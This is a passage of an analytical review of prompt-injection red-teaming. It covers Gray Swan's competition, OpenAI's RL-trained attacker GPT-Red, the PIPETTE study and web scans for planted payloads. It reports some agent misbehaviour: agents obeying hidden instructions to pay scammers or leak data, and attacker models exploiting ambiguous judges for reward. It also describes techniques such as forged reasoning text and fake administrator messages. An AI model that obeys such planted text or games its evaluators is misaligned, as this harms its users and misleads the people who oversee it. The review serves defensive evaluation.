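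Contestants' methods may also have contributed to the pattern. Someone who found a trick on a weak model could refine it until it beat a stronger one, and the result would still work on the weak model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that reusing attacks this way may have inflated the transfer rates. That possibility weakens the evidence for their theory that strong attacks exploit a deeper weakness shared by all models, but it makes little difference to a company whose agent runs on one of the weaker models.

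The replay also shows that testing a model with attacks borrowed from another model can be misleading. The 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, although contestants had broken Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios.

The replay is in some ways a fairer comparison than the competition, because every model faced nearly the same attacks (models without image support again skipped the screen scenarios). Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, at 2.5%, while Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier did worst, at 53% and 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, last in the competition, was at 45%, and its successor Gemini 3 Pro was at 16%. However, the selection favors strong models, since most of its attacks had beaten weak ones. Only 44 had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

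### An upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for a single turn, because contestants saw the conversation and knew the exact action to provoke, down to the identifier of the email that the agent should mark as read. It also helped contestants that the agent was certain to receive the payload and that the payload came near the end of the model's input. The organizers asked companies to switch off any filters that normally protect their models, and reasoning was off for most models. Reasoning seems to have helped Kimi K2 a little, since replayed attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

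Other rules limited the contestants. The attack had to work in one turn, so they couldn't react to the agent's reply or spread the attack over several steps, as Conartist does. They controlled one part of one source and didn't see the full definitions of the agent's tools. They also had to cause one particular harm, whereas a real attacker who fails to steal a password may steal a contract instead.

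The replay disproves the claim if "upper bound" refers to the published rates. On Claude Opus 4.5, the selected attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time, five times the competition's 0.5%, with the same kinds of scenario and a single turn in both. The 44 attacks that had already beaten that model succeeded far more often. The competition's rate is an average over beginners, experts and discarded drafts, so it can't be an upper bound on the best attacker's success rate.

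An equally skilled attacker who had to guess the user's request and the agent's tools would probably have succeeded less often in the same single turn. Rong and colleagues found a similarly steep drop in success when they tried Conartist's learned strategies on altered tasks.

### What Gray Swan published and withheld

Gray Swan published the scenarios and judging software so anyone can test a new model or a new attacker, including an automated one such as the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). It withheld almost all of the payloads, publishing only 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed-weight model. Gray Swan considered these safe to publish because they would not help anyone attack the closed-weight models.

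These attacks are also a poor test of those models, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had failed against them. They are more useful for checking that the software works or for testing an agent built on a weak open model. Researchers who want the full set of 2,679 attacks can ask Gray Swan to run it for them.

Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, to help it train defenses. The UK institute and CAISI, both government bodies, received all the attacks and can check the headline rates. Withholding some attacks from the companies lets later tests use payloads the models haven't trained on. The arrangement seems sensible, though outsiders can't check the rates, a complaint Saban made about several other studies.

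Zorz reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, so a company shouldn't assume that a large set of similar attacks will make its model safer.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. On October 20, 2026, it launched a larger one, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared each week until November 2, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. No results from the larger competition seem to be public yet.

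Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for another competition, held from November 16 to 27. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range is similar to that of the earlier competition, but it's unclear from the tracker's summary whether the contestants used indirect prompt injection, so the two competitions may have measured different things.

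Schneier on Security quotes July 2026 results from an "IPI benchmark" that probably grew out of Gray Swan's competitions. These results are better evidence of change, and they show that the differences between model families had persisted. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from a company other than Anthropic, and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

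Success rates could fall in future competitions without models becoming safer. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. He also said that the models on the public site have guardrails. If these include the filters that organizers asked companies to switch off for the earlier competition, rates from the two competitions will not be comparable.

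## GPT-Red: a model trained to attack

A competition like Gray Swan's needs hundreds of skilled people and lasts a few weeks, while developers release new models every few months. In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections and is available to the company at any time. OpenAI uses it to attack its own models and trains new models to resist the attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier automated attacker that OpenAI built for its browser agent.

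GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train it to attack. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and behavior that earns a reward becomes more likely. OpenAI used about as much computing power as it uses for the same stage of training a recent GPT-5 model, and calls this the largest safety training run anyone has published.

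### Pausing an ordinary task

DTap's simulated workplaces took specialists about 16,000 hours to build. OpenAI avoided much of that work by reusing tasks it already uses to train its models to search the web, write code and handle documents. It can turn almost any of these tasks into an attack test by pausing it at the right moment.

The agent that compares three hotels works as usual until it opens the third hotel's page, where the software pauses the agent before it sees the text. GPT-Red receives the page, the user's latest message and a goal, such as making the agent send a secret to an outside address. It can edit one part of the page, such as a review. The software checks that the edit is allowed, inserts it and lets the agent continue. Judges then check whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished comparing the hotels.

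GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal with a permitted edit. The defending agent earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and completes the user's task. Rewarding the defender only for resisting could teach it to quit whenever a page looks odd. Both models learn from the result, and the next round uses another task.

Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can try drafts on the defending agent, read what the agent did and revise them. It also has a command line, so it can write a short program that tests several wordings a few times each and counts the successes. In an experiment with a different attacker model, revising drafts worked better than the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

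### Edits no outsider could make

An attacker model trained with rewards will use any shortcut the test leaves open. If GPT-Red could rewrite the user's request, it would succeed almost every time and learn nothing useful about prompt injection. OpenAI therefore lets it change only a single tool result or a few unimportant files, such as a downloaded market report. It can't edit instruction files like AGENTS.md or change how a search tool works. Some tasks also limit the payload's length or require a particular format. Programs and language models check every submission, and an invalid one receives no reward.

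Some shortcuts exploit the judging program. In a related exercise, attacker models tried to make a chatbot break its developer's rules. One rule banned emojis and symbols, and an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the judging program counted as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases, so testers who use a trained attacker should read some of its successes before trusting the success rate.

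GPT-Red has advantages over most real attackers. It sees the user's latest message, and during practice it often sees how probable each word of the defender's response was, which can show whether a draft attack came close to working. Its payload also always reaches the agent, while Block's calendar tool often failed to retrieve the planted event.

In other respects, GPT-Red can do less than a real attacker. The owner of a hostile MCP server can poison a tool's description, but GPT-Red can only change what a tool returns. NVIDIA's malicious package wrote its own AGENTS.md file, which GPT-Red is not allowed to do. These limits make GPT-Red a fair imitation of someone who posts a review or sends an email. But its success rates are weak evidence about hostile tools and instruction files, although agents obey these more readily than web pages.

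### Why it trains against many defenders

An attacker trained against a single defender can succeed by repeating one kind of attack. In OpenAI's early experiments with this setup, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a problem known as mode collapse. Keeping the defender fixed while the attacker trained also made mode collapse more likely. The resulting attackers did well against the defender used in training but worse against other models.

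OpenAI therefore trains GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders that also keep learning. Because the defenders have different strengths, the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses. When a defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker's success rate falls until it finds another. In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way also became more robust than those trained against attackers that did not learn, even when those attackers could test and revise their drafts.

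In one experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker on nine fixed defender models, then tried the attacks that had beaten each model on the other eight. Many failed, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the attacks were varied. That is reasonable, but an attack can also fail on another model because its wording suits only the first. The experiment shows that the attacker adapted to the defenders, but not how many different techniques it used.

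### Web pages, email, code and images

GPT-Red trains in several settings, each with its own limits on what it can edit.

| Setting | What GPT-Red can edit |
|---|---|
| Web search and longer research tasks | The text of one website |
| Email and calendars | One item the agent opens, such as an email body or an event description |
| Tools supplied by other developers | The result of one call that could contain outsiders' text |
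| Coding | Selected local files, or one tool result |
| Operating a screen | A set region of a web page, such as a banner or a comment |
| Images in search results and documents | One image, added or replaced |

For attacks through images, GPT-Red uses an image generator and must submit a finished picture. If it replaces an image the agent needs, the new one must preserve the relevant facts. For instance, a scanned financial page must keep its figures, though GPT-Red may add a hostile note beside them. In one example, it made a convincing coffee-shop receipt that included an address to send data to. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages, so its results in those areas are a weaker test.

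During training, an early version of GPT-Red learned to write text resembling the defender's own private reasoning, which the defender then continued as if it were its own. When OpenAI used this technique to override a developer's instructions, the success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. OpenAI calls it a new class of attack, though contestants in Gray Swan's competition also forged agents' reasoning.

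### Better than 464 people?

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of Gray Swan's competition, with scenarios and goals that were not in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

The human figure of 13% is surprisingly low. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and they probably did at least as well against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's technical paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success, so the 13% probably measures how often individual attacks worked. GPT-Red, however, could revise each attack against the target before submitting it. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure with a single untested attack per scenario, and did much better once it could test its drafts. Much of GPT-Red's lead over people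 may therefore come from testing its attacks on the target first.

OpenAI adds that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers. This test fixed the scenario, the payload's location and the goal in advance. Block's team, by contrast, made progress by changing its whole approach, from calendar invitations to a staged meeting to a bug report.

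A second test shows more clearly what the training added. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both had the same tools and could choose which task to attack next and apply what they had learned from earlier ones. Each made three runs. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Since GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, its training is the most likely reason for the difference. However, Codex ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

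### The vending machine

In its most realistic test, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had to make Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation of it, where it could send messages and watch which tools the agent used. After practicing there, it attacked the real machine and achieved all three goals. Its message included fake details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

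The route was realistic, because talking to customers is part of Vendy's job. The simulation was a bigger advantage, because an outsider without a close copy of Vendy would have had to build one or practice on the real machine, where someone might notice the failed attempts. This single test shows that attacks can carry over from a simulation to a real agent, but not how often they do. Block's calendar payload had also worked in rehearsal, but it failed on employees' computers.

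### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI's two accounts differ). To check whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than its training examples, OpenAI ranked one set of attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For further tests, it held back one dataset from each main area, such as web search, and all the advanced coding tasks.

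GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one. These are good results against attacks chosen partly for their strength, but nearly half of the attacks in the worst test may have succeeded.

In the copy of Gray Swan's competition, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. This figure is not comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded.

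GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the 2025 competition, although a judging error initially made one look successful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks in a newer human-written set, from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, 27.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The perfect score on the old attacks therefore poorly predicted performance against the new ones, just as results on AgentDojo's stock attacks had poorly predicted how well the attacks by CAISI's red team would work.

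GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest published failure rate, 0.05%, is for direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, and these are the attacks that matter for an agent that reads strangers' web pages.

OpenAI tested the model without the other defenses in its products, and says real attackers would therefore have lower success rates than those in the competition setting. That is probably right, but how much lower depends on the defenses. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to only 57.1%.

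### When more attacks train a weaker defense

GPT-Red can produce far more attacks than a human team, but their number matters less if most use the same technique. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether a larger collection of successful attacks trains a more robust agent. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning as GPT-Red does, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282.

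The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. Two of the methods repeatedly revised their payloads, making about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the success rate of whichever method worked best, on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. It also includes a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second way of training, in which the agent is trained to repeat what it did when there was no attack.

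| Model and training | Attacks found: RL-Hammer | Attacks found: PISmith | Worst case after RL-Hammer | Worst case after PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 4,282 | 7,132 | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 1,671 | 1,783 | 15.0% | 20.0% |

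Training on the larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of four cases, but only the first gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size. As Zorz notes, the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on randomly selected tasks.

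The first gap may also overstate how much better RL-Hammer's attacks were. The agent trained on them completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 60.8% for the agent trained on PISmith's. Some of the RL-Hammer agent's extra resistance may have come from doing less. The study is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defense, but weak evidence that they usually make it worse.

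### Thousands of attacks, a few techniques

Suppose 20 techniques work on an agent. One tool finds 7,000 attacks that together use four of the techniques, and another finds 4,000 that together use eight. If training on a set of attacks blocks every technique in it, 16 techniques still work after training on the larger set and 12 after training on the smaller one.

Attack tools end up with such collections because repeating a trick that works earns as much reward as finding a new one. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these assess variety in the text rather than in the technique. RL-Hammer could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences. OpenAI had noticed the problem in earlier work, where automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work.

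Using many different settings doesn't solve the problem either. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a competition it ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many used the same few techniques on different kinds of agents. For example, one attack faked a vice president's approval to get an expense claim accepted, and much the same trick made a supply agent order fifty times too much.

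To count techniques, He and colleagues first had a language model explain how each successful attack diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers, x, so that similar explanations got similar lists. From all of these they built a "dictionary", D, of recurring techniques. To describe a new attack, a program looks for the mixture of techniques, γ, that minimizes

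½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁

The first term is small when the mixture matches the explanation closely. The second penalizes mixtures of many techniques, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A language model then reads the descriptions of the main techniques in the mixture and rates how completely they account for the attack, from 0 (a new technique) to 1 (nothing new).

The researchers used this score to measure how well each tool's collection accounted for a family of attacks that neither tool had produced. With Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped improving early in training, although the tool kept finding successful attacks, so most of those later attacks seem to have been variations on techniques it already had.

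PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its attacker an extra reward equal to 1 minus the score, but only if the attack works. A successful attack that known techniques explain completely earns no extra reward, and one they half explain earns 0.5. PIPETTE's collection scored about 0.60 on the same unfamiliar attacks.

Attackers that kept revising their payloads succeeded against agents trained with PIPETTE on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%. But PIPETTE also trains the defending agent in a new way, so its advantage over the other two tools doesn't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

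These results come from small models and tools other than GPT-Red. GPT-Red may have avoided the problem by training against many defenders, but OpenAI's evidence for this is mostly that it read the attacks and found them very diverse. Counting the techniques the way He and colleagues did would be a stronger test and also show whether training on more of GPT-Red's attacks is still worth the expense.

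### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results against automated attackers, but they count different things. The next table includes OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5, released in June, which Digital Applied (2026) quotes.

| Model | Attacker | What counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Each attempt | 3.77% |
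| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Each attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | An adaptive attacker, coding only | Each attempt, with 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | An adaptive attacker, coding only | Each attempt, with 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

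These models already have successors. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and versions 5.1 and 5.2 have followed Claude Fable 5.

The table can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer, because the attackers and tasks differ. Gray Swan's attacks offer a better comparison. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Schneier on Security quotes July figures in which Claude Opus 5 did even better, with attacks succeeding within 15 tries 2.0% of the time.

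Even here, the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in the July figures and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the attacks or the conditions must have differed. Reducing Astra's rate in the same proportion gives a rough estimate of 6%, still higher than Claude Opus 5's.

### When the same company builds both sides

A developer that builds its own attacker can use it to find and fix weaknesses in models before releasing them. It can also give the attacker information that outsiders lack, which speeds up the search. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it. That makes sense, although criminals can already train smaller attackers with published methods such as RL-Hammer and PISmith.

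The defender may learn to resist one attacker's usual methods and look safer than it is. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of about 18, while the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of about three. Part of this difference comes from counting single attempts in one case and 15 in the other. Even so, the smaller improvement probably better indicates how well Astra will resist attackers it hasn't trained against.

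Another test shows how much an automated attacker can miss. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where notes encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, even though GPT-Red had seldom succeeded against it. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. The 52% is not a typical rate, because OpenAI kept revising the test until it provoked bad behavior. OpenAI classifies this as an alignment test rather than a prompt injection test, but an agent that obeys a stranger's note on a message board still puts its user at risk.

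Training a defender against GPT-Red can also leave weaknesses that testing with GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red can't edit AGENTS.md or a tool's description, so its attacks don't train the defender to resist hostile text there, and its success rates don't measure how vulnerable the defender is to such text. Saban's best instruction-file attack usually worked on GPT-5.4, one of the models OpenAI had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

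One remedy is to test with an attacker whose attacks the model has never trained on. OpenAI did this for half of the prompts in its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers are a stronger check because they don't share the developer's assumptions about where an attack can come from. They can't run GPT-Red themselves, so a company choosing between agents should give more weight to results from an attacker that tested all of them. It should also ask each developer whether the model had trained on that attacker's earlier attacks.

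## What real attackers put on the web

GPT-Red, Gray Swan's contestants and Block's red team all attacked on request. Other researchers have searched the public web for payloads that attackers planted on their own initiative. Their findings are a useful check on the tests because they give some idea of what today's attackers want, where they put their payloads and how skilled they are. So far the searches have found thousands of payloads, most of them crude, and no confirmed victims.

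### Google's scan

*AI threats in the wild* (Google, April 2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores a new snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. A program first picked out pages with phrases typical of known prompt injections. Google's model Gemini then judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches came from papers, blog posts and teaching material that quote prompt injections to explain them.

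Many of the genuine payloads were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI tools to include helpful context in their summaries, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious payloads were simple and were meant to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer. Google's example of data theft was a site owner's experiment. Google found no significant use of the more advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

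Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious payloads in February 2026 than in November 2025. It doesn't give the counts behind this percentage, which matter because a rise from 25 payloads to 33 could easily be chance. Counts in the thousands would rule out chance, unless a few people had copied the same text onto many pages.

### Fifteen thousand payloads

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, plus pages from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 prompt injection payloads on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl alone, about one page in 124,000 contained a payload.

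The next table sorts the payloads by goal. Some have more than one goal, so the rows add up to more than the total. A host is roughly one website.

| Goal | Payloads | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the agent's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
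| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive. But there were only 2,042 hosts in all, so at least 1,617 must have had payloads of both kinds. Much of the disruption was probably a protest against companies that collect web pages to train AI.

Site owners wrote 78% of the payloads on their own pages. Tests such as RedTeamCUA usually let the attacker post only a comment or message on somebody else's site. A site owner controls the whole page but has to wait for an agent to visit.

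The payloads were also repetitive and often old. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The Internet Archive had copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained a payload.

Counts like these depend heavily on what researchers count as an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found about half of their 15,387 payloads in HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. These header payloads came from about 1,640 hosts. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, checked 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl and found injection attempts on only 30 sites, 22 of them pranks. Her sample was less than a fifth the size of theirs, but that explains only part of the gap. She also found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems and classed almost all of them as harmless pointers to other files, so her definition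 of an injection may have been narrower.

### The form in which a page arrives

An agent's software has to turn each web page into something the model can read, and the method affects whether a payload works. Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 payloads with different wordings and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every answer by hand.

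| Form of the page | Model followed the payload | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all the code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Source code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models followed the payload in 81 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for three small models reading plain text.

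Most payloads on the web are invisible to human visitors. About 70% are in places that browsers never display, such as headers and comments in the code, and page authors conceal many of the rest. A model that reads the source code can often tell that a passage is invisible, which is a good reason to distrust the passage. If the page is converted to plain text first, the passage looks like any other sentence.

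Many runs with the longer forms also failed because some pages didn't fit in the models' context windows. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text. However, the small models had the most trouble with long inputs and also followed injected instructions most often, so the failures may explain more of the gap than this correction suggests.

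Giving a model only the text of a page can also protect it, because a payload in a header can't reach it. In tests by Andrews, three Claude models in Claude Code saw her test headers but by default didn't act on them. In nine further runs, the user asked them to do whatever the site directed, and they complied in seven.

Documents raise the same problem. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF. People could see only five of the required problems, but software extracting the text could also read a sixth. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth problem anyway. An agent working from a picture of the page would probably have missed that problem. Testers should therefore deliver a payload through the same browser or document reader that the finished product uses.

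The 1.6% figure is a poor guide to agents that can act. The models in this experiment only wrote summaries, so a payload with instructions to delete a database could not do any damage. The experiment also counted each wording once, although the most common template appeared 3,504 times on the web.

### Scams written for machines

Some attackers use payloads to make money. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker that the ad had already passed review. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a checker in real use.

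Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a similar trick. A script for relaying internet traffic contained thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, assuring AI code reviewers that the code was harmless. In both cases the attacker wanted to get past an automated checker. Gray Swan's competition included a dashboard for content moderators, but most published tests attack assistants that carry out tasks for a user, so they may neglect the automated checkers that real attackers already target.

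Unit 42 lists twelve more cases. One page tried to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and others pushed a subscription, a donation or a pair of running shoes. Another contained an instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times. The report gives percentages for each goal but not the total they are based on, and some percentages differ between the text and the charts. For example, attempts to get past content checks make up 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in the chart.

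Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a fake documentation page for a Python package. The scammer filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for the package would find it, and used hidden text to tell the agent that it needed a $3 developer license to fix an error. Anyone who paid, by card or in cryptocurrency, received a worthless key. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the scam didn't depend on agents alone.

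Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox. The four that paid were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models. This payload did better than the mostly absurd ones Khodayari and colleagues collected, probably in part because buying a license can look like a normal step in a programming task. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so some that refused might have paid on another try.

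The second scam imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site as official when they also had the real site to compare. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the other sources did not include the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake site was the only source. A tester could therefore make the same model look safe or vulnerable by changing the other sources it receives.

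Zscaler also lists the running-shoe site that Unit 42 reported, as one of ten sites linked to the same GitHub account, so adding the two companies' cases together would count some of one attacker's work twice. The site's payload presents the purchase as a test that the agent must not fail. That could be part of the trick, or the site could be somebody's experiment.

### Payloads found and victims confirmed

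None of these studies identifies anyone who lost money or data to a payload. Google and Khodayari et al. searched for text, which can't show whether an agent obeyed it. Palo Alto Networks writes that attackers are "actively" weaponizing the technique, but its evidence shows only that they have published payloads.

Zscaler comes closest to finding a victim. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page asked for, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier attacks. Zscaler also describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact", although no real money was at risk. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in an OECD incident database, states that the scams caused financial losses. Anyone counting incidents from that database would include losses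 that Zscaler's report doesn't establish.

In May 2026, Darktrace's *How email delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* (2026) reported only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection. The true number is probably higher, because a tricked agent may still give a normal answer, a $3 charge is easy to overlook, and companies have little reason to publicize their losses. The fake Postmark server did have real users, but its attack didn't require persuading a model.

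### What a web scan misses

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid automated collection, so it excludes most social media. It also contains no private emails, calendars or company documents. EchoLeak and Operation Pale Fire both used such channels, so a scan of the public web would have missed both.

Criminals are interested in these channels too. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums advertise tools for indirect prompt injection, including through calendar invitations. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports prices starting at about $150 a month, though several of the tools are still experimental and there is no proof of wide use. Other attackers have a single target. On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid prompt injections in court filings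 and hid more after being caught.

A hostile site can also send its payload only to agents and a clean page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Andrews found 139 sites that already label visitors in their headers as AI bots or not, and 136 of them had classified the archive's crawler as an AI bot.

The main limitation of the scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues is that both searched for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their payloads openly try to replace the model's task, but a search for such phrases will mostly find payloads that do this. It would miss an attack like Conartist's, which plants plausible false information without giving an obvious order. The scans also miss payloads in images and most payloads in other languages. They are good evidence that crude attacks are common, but we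 can't conclude from them that sophisticated attacks are rare.

### Which attacker should a test copy?

The field studies leave testers with a choice between copying what attackers do now and copying what a capable attacker could do.

The argument for copying present attackers, which also underlies adversary emulation, is that a company loses money to attacks that happen. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 random web pages a day. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, it would meet a payload about every 12 days. If it obeyed 1.6% of them, it would be hijacked about once in two years, usually by a prank. It would meet a data-stealing payload about once in 33 years. The company can't learn much about its likely losses next year from a government red team's 81% success rate, and relying on that rate could lead it to buy a defense that does more harm than the attacks. PIGuard, for example,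 roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks that one agent completed.

This calculation has a weakness, because agents don't read random pages. The scammer in Zscaler's report tried to get his page to the top of the search results for one package, where a coding agent would likely find it. An attacker can also email a payload directly to a company, without waiting for an agent to visit a page.

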